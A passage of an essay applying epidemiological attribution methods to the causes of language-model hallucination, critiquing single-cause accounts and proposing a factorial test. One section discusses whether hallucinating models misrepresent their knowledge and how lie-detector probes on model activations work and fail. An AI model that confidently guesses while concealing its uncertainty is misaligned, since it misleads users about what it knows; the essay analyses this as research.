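Epidemiologists usually cannot remove a cause and count again, so they estimate what would have happened from people who were not exposed to it. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives the formula that Morton Levin introduced in 1953:

attributable fraction = *p*(*RR* − 1) / [1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)]

Here *p* is the share of the population exposed to the cause, and *RR* is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among the rest. In the example, *p* is 40%. The model gives wrong answers to 85.5% of the questions whose answers it cannot produce and to 5% of the others, so *RR* is 17.1 and the formula gives 86.6%.

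The direct count gave 91.9%, a difference of 20 errors. Levin's formula assumes that a model with the 400 missing facts would still get 5% of those questions wrong, as it does with the other 600, while the table assumes that it would get them all right. Levin's assumption is probably more realistic.

Levin's formula can also produce totals that are too high when causes do not overlap. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes two exposures that never occur in the same person. One doubles the risk of cancer for 20% of the population, and the other triples it for 30%. The formula attributes 16.7% of cases to the first and 37.5% to the second, a total of 54.2%, although removing both exposures would prevent only 44.4% of cases. The total is too high because the formula treats everyone without a given exposure as having the baseline risk, including people with the other exposure. Counting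 the extra cases from each exposure directly gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to the correct 44.4%. A tester who can rerun a model with a cause removed should therefore do that instead of using the formula.

Even a correct fraction applies only to the population it was calculated for. Greenland and Robins give the example of phenylketonuria, a genetic condition that can cause severe intellectual disability, but only in people whose diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. Where nobody eats much of it, the gene's attributable fraction is close to zero. Similarly, if the model guessed on 10% of the 400 questions instead of 90%, it would make 38 errors on them instead of 342. The fraction for missing facts would fall from 92% to 56%, even though the model would lack the same facts.

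### Ways to make the shares add up to 100%

To count each error only once, researchers need a rule for errors that two causes share. The statisticians Eide and Gefeller proposed removing causes one at a time and attributing to each the cases that disappear when it is removed. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* repeats their example of chronic cough. Smoking accounts for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and workplace dust together account for 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, the remaining 10.0% is attributed to dust.

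In the 1,000-question example, whichever cause goes first is credited with 91.9% and the next with nothing. Ferguson and colleagues show that the total is the same in any order, but here the team that starts first gets all the credit.

Shares that depend on the order in which causes are removed make sense when the causes are actually removed in a known order. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests them for health programmes that governments introduce in steps. Similarly, a company that has already changed its model's answering policy needs to know how many of the remaining errors more data would prevent.

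The calculation must also account for how one cause affects another. Ferguson and colleagues note that a better diet can lower blood pressure, which changes how many strokes a later blood pressure programme could prevent. In language models, a remedy for one cause can make another worse. For example, fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts can make it more likely to invent others.

Eide and Gefeller average over all possible orders to avoid choosing one. Two causes have two possible orders, and five causes have 120. Missing facts get 91.9% of the responsibility in one order and none in the other, an average of 46%. Guessing also gets 46%, and other causes get 8%. This is the same calculation as the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings among its members.

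The averages add up to 100%, but the 46% does not predict the result of any remedy. Supplying the missing facts prevents 92% of the errors if the model still guesses and none if it has stopped guessing.

The average also gives equal weight to every order, including those that nobody would choose, and it depends on how finely someone divides the causes. If a researcher adds the lack of a search tool as a third condition for each of the 342 errors, each condition gets 31%. Missing facts and missing search, which both concern access to knowledge, together get 61%, up from 46% for missing facts alone, although the model is the same. A team could make a rival's area look more important, or more at fault, by splitting it in two.

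Lee and Wu instead give the interaction its own share. They group cases by which measured causes are in the causal pie that produced each case. The table compares the results for the example.

| Method | Missing facts | Guessing | Both together | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attributable fractions | 92% | 92% | Not separated | 8% |
| Remove missing facts first | 92% | 0% | Not separated | 8% |
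| Remove guessing first | 0% | 92% | Not separated | 8% |
| Average over both orders | 46% | 46% | Not separated | 8% |
| Report the interaction separately | 0% | 0% | 92% | 8% |

The bottom row is the most informative because it shows that neither cause produces these errors without the other. It also makes it easy to forecast the effect of removing one cause. For example, Lee and Wu attribute 19.7% of oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the two together and 34.7% to neither. A programme that ended betel chewing would therefore prevent 45.6% of these deaths, which is the betel share plus the joint share.

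Their method assumes that a measured factor can contribute to a case when present but not when absent. That can be wrong for language models. Suppose, as Levin's formula does, that the model gets 5% of questions wrong even when it has the facts. If it never guesses, it abstains on the 400 questions and gets none wrong. If it is then given the facts, it answers all 400 and gets 20 wrong. Supplying the facts has added errors, so missing facts get a share of −5% when they are fixed second. Few users would object, since the model also gives 380 more right answers.

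Lee and Wu leave open how the partners in an interaction should split its share.

### Why there may be nothing to divide

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 article on genetics, compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks shows how much he contributed. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to decide who did more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, nobody can assign quantities to the causes of an individual event.

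Some causes in physics are like the two bricklayers. In the 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics provides an answer because it has a separate law for each force. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 metres per second squared, and electricity alone by 1 in the same direction, the total is 4 and gravity contributes three quarters of it.

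Missing facts and guessing do not combine in this way. They produce a false answer only when the model lacks the fact and guesses instead of abstaining, so either cause alone produces no errors, but together they produce 342.

It is reasonable to separate the 30 other errors from the 342, because they occur on different questions and have different causes. But the 342 can't be sensibly divided between missing facts and guessing, because each of those errors required both.

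Researchers sometimes try to avoid the problem with analysis of variance, which divides the differences between cases instead of the cases themselves. For hallucination, they would ask how much of the variation in error rates is associated with differences in knowledge and how much with differences in answering policy. Lewontin objects that the result depends on the sample. The table below shows why, using error rates from the example.

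| | Model always guesses | Model never guesses |
|---|---|---|
| It can produce the answer | 5% wrong | 5% wrong |
| It cannot produce the answer | 95% wrong | 0% wrong |

If all four combinations are equally common, the error rates have a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. If the model could answer none of the questions, the standard deviation would rise to 47.5 points, even though all differences in knowledge would be gone, because the answering policy matters only on questions the model cannot answer. If the model could answer every question, the standard deviation would be zero. So the share of variation associated with a cause does not predict how the total variation would change if that cause stopped varying.

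Lewontin recommends studying the whole table, which geneticists call a norm of reaction when it relates genes and environments to a trait. He makes an exception for causes whose effects add up, meaning that a change in one makes the same difference whatever the level of the other. Analysis of variance can then estimate how the causes work.

### Errors that would have happened anyway

Attributable fractions can also understate a cause's contribution. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, but the shell might have killed him anyway. They call a case "excess" if it would not have occurred without the exposure, and "etiologic" if the exposure played a part in it. The usual attributable fraction counts only excess cases.

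The number of cases is often not enough to determine how many are etiologic. In another of their examples, 24 people develop leukaemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation, and 18 would have done so without it. The radiation may have caused six cases and had nothing to do with the rest. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, so that it contributed to all 24 and moved six of them into the 20-year period. The excess fraction is 25% either way, but radiation played a part in 25% of the cases on the first explanation and 100% on the second. A larger study could not show which explanation is right unless researchers knew how radiation causes the disease.

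A language model's error can also have backup causes. Suppose a museum's AI assistant reads a web page that names the wrong sculptor for a statue, and the model would have given the same wrong name from memory. Deleting the page would not prevent the error, and correcting the model's memory may not either if the model trusts the page. In that case, each cause would have an attributable fraction of zero for this error, and a tester who removed only one at a time would miss both.

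Greenland and Robins recommend the excess fraction when all that matters is whether an outcome occurs by a certain time. That fits most decisions about hallucination, since a developer wants to know how many false answers would disappear. A court deciding what caused one harmful answer may need to know whether a factor played any part, which error counts alone cannot show.

### Can causes contribute by degrees?

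Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, agrees with Lewontin's criticism of analysis of variance but argues that one can quantitatively divide responsibility for even a single event among its causes. The division depends on what one compares the event with. Northcott defines a cause's strength as the level of the effect with the cause minus the level of the effect under a stated alternative, with the same background conditions.

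In his invented example, a genetically modified plant grows to 85 units with expensive fertiliser. It would have grown to 55 with average fertiliser, and an ordinary breed would have grown to 80 with the expensive fertiliser. Relative to those alternatives, the fertiliser contributed 30 units and the breed 5. Compared with having no genes or no environment, each contributed the full 85.

Northcott's approach can rank the causes of hallucination if the comparison is explicit. In the 1,000-question example, supplying a quarter of the missing facts would prevent about 86 errors, while halving the guessing rate would prevent 171. Guessing is about twice as strong a cause as missing facts by that comparison, but a different pair of changes could reverse the order. The numbers still don't have to add up to 100%.

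*Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) argues that degrees of causation are useful even if there is no single correct way to measure them. Scientists often have too many causes to choose from. One map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and is hard to use without knowing which matter most. The paper cites research covering 16 subjects in which people made better choices when they received only the causal information they needed than when they received a complex model.

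In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) deny that causation between individual events comes in degrees. They imagine that one of them had the article's main idea, another put in the most hours and a third wrote most of the words. Ideas, hours and words each matter for some purpose, but they see no sensible way to choose one as the measure of causal contribution. For example, the others might owe the most gratitude to the one who had the idea, yet still expect her to do the rewriting because she had put in so little work.

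This disagreement matters less for hallucination than it may seem. Baron and colleagues accept that one cause can plausibly be stronger than another across a population, and a developer usually cares about a population of thousands of answers. They also argue that people can directly cite whatever makes one cause seem greater than another, without turning it into a degree of causation. A developer can likewise report that ending guessing would prevent 342 errors and lose 18 right answers, which is more informative than reporting that guessing is 46% responsible.

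People's intuitive rankings of causes can also mislead them. Illari and colleagues describe a study in which winning a prize requires both rolling a six and tossing heads. People rate the six as more of a cause because it is less likely. Similarly, an engineer who expects models to guess might blame an error mainly on missing data, while a colleague who expects gaps in the data might blame guessing.

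### Trivial causes

A model can hallucinate only if it answers and has electricity. Answering and the electricity supply are therefore causes of every hallucination, and each has an attributable fraction of 100%, higher than that of either missing facts or guessing.

Neither explains why some answers are false and others true. The model in the example answered 960 questions and got 39% of them wrong. It guessed 360 of the answers, and 95% of those were wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. Guessing distinguishes most of the wrong answers from the right ones, whereas answering is common to both. If the model stopped answering, it would avoid all 372 errors but lose all 588 right answers. If it stopped guessing, it would avoid 342 errors and lose 18 right answers.

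The vague phrase "too willing to answer" can hide the difference. It may mean that the model guesses when it does not know, or only that a model has to answer before it can give a false answer. To find out which, a tester should make the model decline more often and count the right answers lost along with the wrong ones.

Averaging over orders does not solve this problem, because it gives electricity a third of the 342 errors if someone lists it as a cause beside missing facts and guessing. No formula excludes trivial causes, so people have to exclude them before doing the calculation. Courts also make such choices. According to Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts use ordinary causal judgments to decide which of the many necessary conditions for a harm count as causes for legal responsibility.

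### Causal shares, blame and the duty to fix

Even if researchers could agree on how to divide the causes, that would not settle who is to blame. When a person's lung cancer required both asbestos and smoking, Greenland and Robins regard each as fully responsible in a causal sense. They consider how much each responsible party should pay to be a legal question, not a scientific one. They note that courts at the time usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay full compensation, even when the victim smoked.

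Blame can depend on how badly someone behaved as well as on how much harm they caused. Baron and colleagues imagine a company bankrupted by two directors, one who lost a million dollars through mild carelessness and another who lost only a hundred thousand through gross negligence. The grossly negligent director may deserve more blame despite causing less of the loss. Illari and colleagues, who defend degrees of causation, agree that such degrees cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

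Suppose the museum's assistant invents a sculptor's name. The only record of the real name is in an archive that has never put its catalogue online. The developer trained the model with rewards that favoured guessing, and the museum had turned off a tool that could search the archive's internal database. A different decision by any of the three would have prevented the error. The archive had no duty to publish its catalogue, so it deserves little blame. The developer may deserve more, especially if it knew about the guessing. But the museum can prevent the next error now by turning the tool back on, and it may have a duty to do so even if the developer was mostly at fault for the first one.

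### A factorial test for a laboratory

A laboratory can avoid many of these difficulties by measuring errors under every combination of the suspected causes. Statisticians call this a factorial experiment. Four causes with two settings each give 16 combinations, all of which a tester can create without retraining the model:

| Suspected cause | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answer | The prompt does not contain the answer | It includes a passage that states the answer |
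| Guessing | The prompt asks for a best guess | It sets a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer |
| Weak recall | Thinking is off | Thinking is on |
| Distracting text | The prompt includes a related document without the answer | It does not include that document |

The test could run as follows:

1. Write 500 questions about real facts and 500 about invented people and places, which the model cannot have stored.
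2. Ask every question eight times under each of the 16 combinations, for a total of 128,000 replies.
3. Count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for each combination. When a question is about an invented person and the prompt lacks the answer, only an abstention is acceptable.
4. Compare the results with each cause present and absent, at every setting of the other three.

Calderon and colleagues put the cost of their much larger set of questions at about $500 for a leading model, so this test might cost a few hundred dollars, or more if the documents are long.

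The laboratory should publish the counts for all 16 combinations, not only a share for each cause. Anyone can then calculate a remedy's effect with the other causes present or absent, and errors with backup causes will show up when the tester removes both causes. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each combination's error rate is at most about 1.6 percentage points. An interaction between two causes involves four error rates, so its standard error can be about 3 points. The test would easily detect an interaction of 50 points but could miss one of 3.

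Calculating shares from every combination of causes does not guarantee a reliable ranking. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* used data on 1,306 people to calculate Shapley values for five health problems that might contribute to liver scarring. The calculation used all 32 combinations, but none of the values differed significantly from zero, so the paper presents its ranking as descriptive only.

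Changing the prompt shows how a finished model responds to an instruction, but not how training produced its usual answering policy. To study that, the laboratory could train two copies of the same pretrained model, one with a reward that treats abstentions as errors and the other with a reward that scores them between right and wrong answers. It would then test both with an ordinary prompt.

Pretraining is the expensive part of the experiment, but the laboratory does not need a separate run for every fact. It can invent 10,000 people and randomly assign each to appear 0, 1, 10 or 100 times in the training text of a single model. Random assignment keeps the frequent names from being more famous or easier to learn than the rare ones. After pretraining, the laboratory trains two copies of the model, one with each of the two rewards. A single pretraining run therefore covers all eight combinations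 of frequency and reward.

Testing the effect of a property of the whole training text, such as its singleton rate, requires separate pretraining runs. A small experiment might compare two singleton rates with four runs each, so that chance differences between runs are not mistaken for an effect. A common estimate of the number of operations in one run is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens. The costs below assume 20 tokens per parameter and a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour.

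| Parameters | One run | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | about $200 | about $1,700 |
| 7 billion | about $10,000 | about $82,000 |
| 70 billion | about $1 million | about $8 million |

These are rough figures for computation alone and leave out staff, failed runs and post-training. Under these assumptions, a model ten times as large costs a hundred times as much, because it also trains on ten times as much text. Developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which would raise the cost further.

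A laboratory would therefore probably run the full experiment on small models and repeat only a few combinations on a large one. It should not assume that each cause matters as much in the large model as in the small ones. In Google's Gemma models, encoding failures became rarer and recall failures more common as the models grew, so an experiment on the smallest model alone would have greatly overstated the importance of missing knowledge in the largest model and greatly understated the importance of recall.

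## Test one-cause explanations by the remedies they recommend

A developer who cannot run a factorial test may have to rely on someone else's explanation of hallucination. Several well-known explanations each treat one cause as central, and they recommend different remedies. The developer can judge such an explanation by supposing that its remedy works perfectly and asking which errors would remain.

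### Hallucination as an incentive problem

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues propose treating hallucination as an incentive problem. They want the leading benchmarks to adopt open rubrics that penalise wrong answers. They argue that new hallucination benchmarks would not be enough, because a model that abstains would still lose points on all the others.

Kalai and colleagues trace the original errors to pretraining and use grading to explain why later training does not remove them. This is a narrower claim than that bad grading causes hallucination and better grading would cure it. They credit retrieval, consistency checks and training on human feedback with reducing hallucination, and they note that rates have fallen substantially since the early models. They conclude that further progress may depend as much on what developers measure as on what they build.

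They also have good reason not to rely on better knowledge alone. Some questions, such as when someone with an unlisted birthday was born, have no answer in any available source. Even a model with perfect search would have to abstain on those.

There is strong evidence that rewards affect how often a model abstains, but much weaker evidence that public benchmarks determine those rewards. Even if new benchmarks changed every developer's rewards, several problems would remain. Kalai and colleagues themselves attribute miscounted letters to the way models represent text. A model that assigns high confidence to a false answer, as the models Simhi and colleagues tested sometimes did, will give that answer under almost any penalty for errors. And a model that abstains when asked for someone's birthday still doesn't give the user the date.

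### Hallucination as shameless guessing

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander compares models to pupils taking an exam. A pupil who knows nothing about the cotton gin could write an essay crediting it to Thomas Edison, with a tiny chance of earning a mark, but most pupils would be too embarrassed. Alexander writes that models have no shame, and that training rewarded their correct guesses without punishing the wrong ones. He therefore finds it more interesting to ask why models sometimes *don't* hallucinate, and answers that companies reduce hallucinations in post-training.

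That question is useful because it draws attention to how a model that guesses differs from one that abstains. But pretraining does penalize wrong guesses. As a commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out, a model in pretraining assigns a probability to every possible next token rather than picking a single word. The lower the probability it gave the real next token, the larger the penalty. The standard penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is that probability. The table applies it to a text that states an unfamiliar person's birthday, treating each date as one token.

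| What the model predicts | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for all 365 dates | 5.9 |
| 99% for one wrong date, the rest spread over the other dates | 10.5 |
| 99% for "I don't know", the rest spread over all dates | 10.5 |

Pretraining penalizes a confident wrong guess, but it penalizes "I don't know" just as much when the text gives a date. Alexander's description better fits reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scoring, where a wrong answer and an abstention earn the same reward. A harsher penalty in pretraining would not teach a model to abstain, so developers have to change the rewards in post-training.

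Alexander presents hallucination as a gap between what training rewards and what people want. He does not propose a specific remedy, but this view suggests rewarding abstention, which would leave the same errors uncorrected as the benchmark proposal.

An unsigned comment, apparently Alexander's because it refers to "an earlier draft of this article", says the draft included a second explanation. It involved a man with Wernicke's who seemed to believe the nonsense he was saying. Another commenter describes the condition as damage to a part of the brain important for memory. The first commenter now considers this explanation a red herring, and could not see how training would encourage such errors or how they would interact with exam-style guessing.

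The draft may have been closer to the truth. A model can fail to recall a fact even if nothing in training encourages it to, just as people forget names without being rewarded for it. The causal pies also suggest that the two causes combine when the model fails to recall the answer and guesses anyway. An explanation that leaves out memory also leaves out the remedy of improving recall, which would let the model answer the question instead of only stopping it from guessing.

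One commenter found an example of this kind of failure by asking Google's AI Mode to list Agatha Christie's novels with their murderers. Most of the entries the commenter checked were right, but several were wrong. The list named the wrong culprits for *The Mystery of the Blue Train*, but the tool answered correctly when asked about that novel alone. That error resembles the recall failures in WikiProfile, though this is one person's test and the tool may have searched the web. Failed recall may not explain the other errors, since the tool's answers about *Elephants Can Remember* were still garbled when the commenter asked about that novel separately.

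### Do models show signs of deception when they hallucinate?

Alexander supports his account by writing that when researchers observe a model while it hallucinates, features related to deception are active, so it fails a lie detector test. He infers that the model gives its best guess while knowing that the guess is probably wrong. He does not name the researchers, and the published work on lie detectors gives reasons to doubt that the claim holds in general.

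Whether a hallucinating model is lying depends partly on what counts as a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and takes the model's belief to be what it consistently says when under no pressure to lie. A model that invents a birthday believes no other date, so by this definition it is not lying about the date. It could still be misrepresenting how much it knows, as Alexander's pupil does.

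*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) criticises most previous work for conflating hallucination with intentional deception, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) finds that older honesty benchmarks often mix lack of knowledge with deception. A detector developed on such data could be labelled a deception detector even if it responds to a model's ignorance.

Detectors can also respond to something unrelated to honesty. Most are linear probes, which calculate a score from a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. Researchers choose the weights by comparing examples, which vary widely. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight such probes, including one that uses a single pair, the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?". Al Zami and colleagues built one of their detectors by having models play characters who either hid or admitted what they knew. It flagged nearly every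 reply of "I do not know", whether or not it was true.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) tests a different type of detector and gives more direct evidence against the idea that any false answer looks like a lie. The detector uses a model's replies to unrelated follow-up questions to estimate the probability that the model had been lying. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with incorrect ones, that probability stayed low. But the model had not produced those false answers itself, so the test does not settle what happens during a real hallucination.

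There is better evidence that models have an internal signal of whether they know an answer. Al Zami and colleagues compared 60 questions that a model could answer with 60 that nobody could, and put the same scripted denial after each one so that wording could not explain the difference in internal activity. The signal separated false denials from true ones in two models, and narrowly in a third, but failed in a fourth. This fits the circuit that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and suggests that some models register uncertainty, but it does not show that they intend to deceive.

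One commenter on Alexander's essay wondered whether the "deception" features might encode uncertainty instead. Researchers could test this by recording the features' activity while a model gives a confident invented answer, an openly labelled guess and a deliberate lie. If the features are as active for the labelled guess as for the other two, they track uncertainty. If they are active only for the lie and the confident invention, that would support Alexander's account.

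### Hallucination as a product of the architecture

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that predict the next token by relating the tokens in a text to one another. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer captures which words tend to occur together and represents nothing about the world. In their view, where the training text is sparse, the model fills the gap with words that fit the pattern. It cannot withhold an answer because it must always produce another token. A low probability shows only that a phrase is unusual. They concede that incentives may reduce guessing, but hold that only an external system for checking facts can eliminate hallucination.

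Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that pretraining optimizes for probable text and has no separate test for truth. But a transformer can withhold an answer by writing "I don't know". They anticipate this reply and describe such abstentions as a learned pattern of words, triggered by contexts that resemble earlier examples. Users need the pattern to appear when the model lacks the answer, and to some extent it does. GPT-5-mini, for example, tended to abstain on the SimpleQA questions it was less likely to answer correctly. The signal that Al Zami and colleagues measured also contradicts the claim that nothing inside the model corresponds to ignorance.

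The errors are not specific to transformers either. In their 2025 preprint, the OpenAI researchers note that their analysis of errors does not rely on transformers or next-word prediction, and that it also covers models that search for information. A developer who replaced the transformer but kept the same training goal should expect many of the same errors.

### The Licensing Oracle experiment

Ackermann and Emanuilov base their case largely on an experiment of their own, reported in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). The Oracle is a program that checks a model's claims against a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form subject, relation, object, such as "Colorado River, traverses, Colorado". It works as follows:

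1. The program retrieves the part of the graph that is relevant to the question.
2. The language model writes an answer using those facts.
3. A second program extracts the factual claims from the answer.
4. The Oracle checks that each claim is in the graph and obeys certain rules, for example that a river's source is higher than its mouth.
5. If any claim fails, the user sees "I don't know".

The researchers generated 17,726 questions and answers about U.S. rivers and built a graph of 118,047 facts. They compared the Oracle with unaided models, two kinds of fine-tuning and ordinary retrieval.

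| System | Questions tested | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, unaided | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on river facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unaided | 4,208 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, unaided | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with ordinary retrieval | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Retrieval from the graph, with the Oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

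With the Oracle, the system gave no false answers to questions the graph could not support, and every abstention was appropriate. Both results held in a second test, on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which, where accuracy was 89.0%. Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that hallucination comes from the architecture and that changing incentives cannot remove it.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

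The perfect scores result largely from how the researchers defined them. The researchers count an abstention as appropriate if the graph does not support the claim, and the Oracle always abstains in that case. The evaluation also assumes that the second program extracts every claim correctly. Whether the answers are true depends on the graph, and a language model filled in about 15% of its attributes. If one of those is wrong, the Oracle will approve a false answer. The Oracle also rejected only half of the claims that broke its logical rules, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee.

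Most of the gain in accuracy came from retrieval. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite relevant passages raised its accuracy by 39 percentage points without any change to its architecture. The Oracle itself contributed by replacing wrong answers with abstentions. That could be valuable, since ordinary retrieval left 10.5% of questions without a right answer, but the paper does not report how many of those questions received false answers.

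Ackermann and Emanuilov fine-tuned one small model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced its wrong answers. This hardly tested incentives, because they did not train the model with a reward for abstaining or state a penalty for wrong answers. The model's abstentions were appropriate 56.7% of the time. The researchers call this close to chance, but if a model abstained at random, its share of appropriate abstentions would match the share of test questions that call for abstention, which need not be half. Wei and colleagues changed the reward and cut wrong answers by more than half in Llama 3.1 8B, which is also a transformer.

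The other fine-tuning result is also odd, because Gemma's accuracy fell by half after the researchers trained it on all the river questions and then apparently tested it on the same ones. The model may have been trained badly, so the result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning can achieve. The researchers also ran each condition only once, on different numbers of questions.

Even a flawless experiment of this kind could not identify the cause, because the Oracle blocks a false claim whether the model lacked the fact, failed to recall it or misread a document. Similarly, boiling water kills cholera bacteria whether they came from a leaking sewer or a dirty bucket, so killing them does not reveal the source.

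Ackermann and Emanuilov claim less in the experimental paper than in the rebuttal. They say the Oracle complements better training, and acknowledge that it does not suit creative writing, open-ended conversation or matters of judgment. It also cannot yet check an inference that combines several facts, or handle facts that change over time. An assistant that relied on it would have to decline to answer questions on most subjects or answer them without the check.

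### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Mathematical proofs also appear to support the view that hallucination is built in. Mohsin and colleagues prove that, for any list of models that a computer program could generate, there is some set of correct answers on which every model errs at least once. Their method, diagonalisation, goes back to Georg Cantor's proof that some infinities are larger than others. They number the models and the questions, take model 1's answer to question 1, model 2's answer to question 2 and so on, and define the truth as something different each time. Here is a small version with three models:

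| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **"I don't know"** |
| Truth, defined afterwards | No | Yes | Yes |

Each model fails on the question in bold, but model 3 stated nothing false. The theorem counts its abstention as a hallucination only because it differs from the correct answer. The correct answers in this table also depend on the models' replies, so the proof does not identify any real question that a model must get wrong.

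A second theorem extends the result from one error per model to infinitely many. The printed proof mistakenly assigns question *k* to model *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always model *k*, so it still establishes only one error per model. Assigning infinitely many questions to each model would repair the proof. The repaired theorem has the same limitation, because abstentions still count as errors.

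The same reply applies to the theorem about the halting problem. A program asked whether some code halts could run it for an hour, then answer "yes" if it has stopped and "I don't know" if it hasn't, without ever being wrong.

Mohsin and colleagues' argument about capacity is more relevant to everyday use. A model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, however long developers train it. But a missing fact leads to a falsehood only if the model answers without looking it up.

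The proofs therefore show that every model will be unable to answer some questions correctly. They do not show that it must state falsehoods instead, or how often it will. Even infinitely many failures could be rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only seven among the first million whole numbers. The proofs apply to both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, so they cannot explain why o4-mini gave so many more wrong answers on SimpleQA.

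Abstention can also leave some errors in place, because a model has to detect when it should abstain, and it may have learned a falsehood that gives no sign of being wrong. The non-hallucinating system in the 2025 preprint, which uses a database and a calculator, depends on the database being correct. An assistant that answers a wide range of questions will probably always make some errors, for practical reasons that the theorems do not cover.

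### How naming one cause can mislead

The table lists the predicted effects of two of the recommended remedies on errors from earlier sections. The predictions are based on how each remedy works, and they assume that the fact database is accurate and that the checker blocks every claim it cannot find there.

| Error | Reward abstention | Check every claim against a database |
|---|---|---|
| Invented birthday | The model abstains, but the user still lacks the date | Blocks the false date |
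| Wrong answer that the model is sure of | Little effect | Blocks it |
| Miscounted letters | Little effect if the model is sure | Blocks right and wrong counts alike |
| Summary that names the present prime minister where the article names a former one | Little effect | May approve it, because the claim is true of the world |
| Description of a photograph that never arrived | Probably prevents it | Also blocks descriptions of real photographs |

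No column covers every row without serious side effects, and both remedies overlook a simple fix. For the missing photograph, a company only needs software that confirms the file has arrived. A team convinced that hallucination is an incentive problem might instead wait for new benchmarks, while one convinced that it is architectural might start building a knowledge graph.

A one-cause explanation can also hide an interaction between causes. Suppose a team blames guessing alone and trains its model with a large penalty for errors. Wrong answers become rare, so the team considers its diagnosis confirmed. But many of the new abstentions may concern facts the model has stored and could recall if allowed to think first. The team will not look for these abstentions if it counts only wrong answers.

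Some explanations seem to cover everything because they are too general. *brambleboy's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the usual partial explanations do not account for all the strange forms of hallucination at once. It proposes instead that a model's output is simply a prediction of what a hypothetical AI assistant might say. That may be true of every hallucination, but it is equally true of every correct answer, so it does not explain why one reply is false and another is not. The claim that a transformer merely continues patterns has the same weakness, and neither explanation helps a developer choose between two versions of a model.

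### When naming one cause helps

The case for naming one cause is that prevention does not require a complete explanation. Removing one contributing cause prevents every case that depends on it. Iodised salt is an example. People develop goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, where the soil is poor in iodine and their diet contains little seafood. Adding iodine to salt prevents most such cases without changing the soil or getting people to eat more seafood. Iodised salt is worth using even though it does not prevent goitre from other causes, such as autoimmune disease.

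Naming one cause can also make people act. Lamba and colleagues' ten causes give developers little idea of where to begin, whereas "stop rewarding guesses" is an instruction they can follow and test. It also reaches benchmark makers, whom a list of technical faults might miss. A few of them could change the incentives for every developer at once, which no single company can do by improving its own data. Alexander's phrase "shameless guesses" has a similar advantage over "hallucinations", because it reminds readers that a model could have declined to guess.

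A one-cause account can therefore be incomplete as an explanation and still recommend a good remedy. Whether it does depends on how many errors the named cause contributes to, whether anyone can change that cause, and how many right answers the change would lose. Guessing is a good target by the first two criteria, since it contributes to many kinds of error and developers have reduced it by changing rewards. The loss of right answers varies widely with the size of the penalty, as Mohamadi and colleagues found in mathematics. The transformer architecture contributes to nearly every error in current models, but replacing it would be expensive and might not help.

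An external checker can be a good choice even for someone who rejects the theory behind it. A hospital pharmacy with a complete and accurate list of drug doses could use one to block any dose not on the list. The checker would work the same way whether the error came from guessing, faulty recall or misreading a document. But if the list did not distinguish between patients, the checker would approve a correct adult dose that the model had recommended for a child.

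## Choose which causes to act on first

After measuring its model's errors under every combination of causes, a laboratory still has to decide which cause to fix first. The choice depends on how fully and easily each cause can be fixed, as well as on its attributable fraction, which assumes a perfect remedy. Some causes have no remedy. For example, no search tool can supply a fact that nobody recorded. Other causes produce few errors but are easy to remove, such as failed uploads, which a simple file check can catch.

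A more useful figure is the preventable share, the share of errors that an available, imperfect remedy would remove. A developer has to weigh it against the remedy's cost and account for any right answers the remedy adds or loses.

### The 1,000 questions with imperfect remedies

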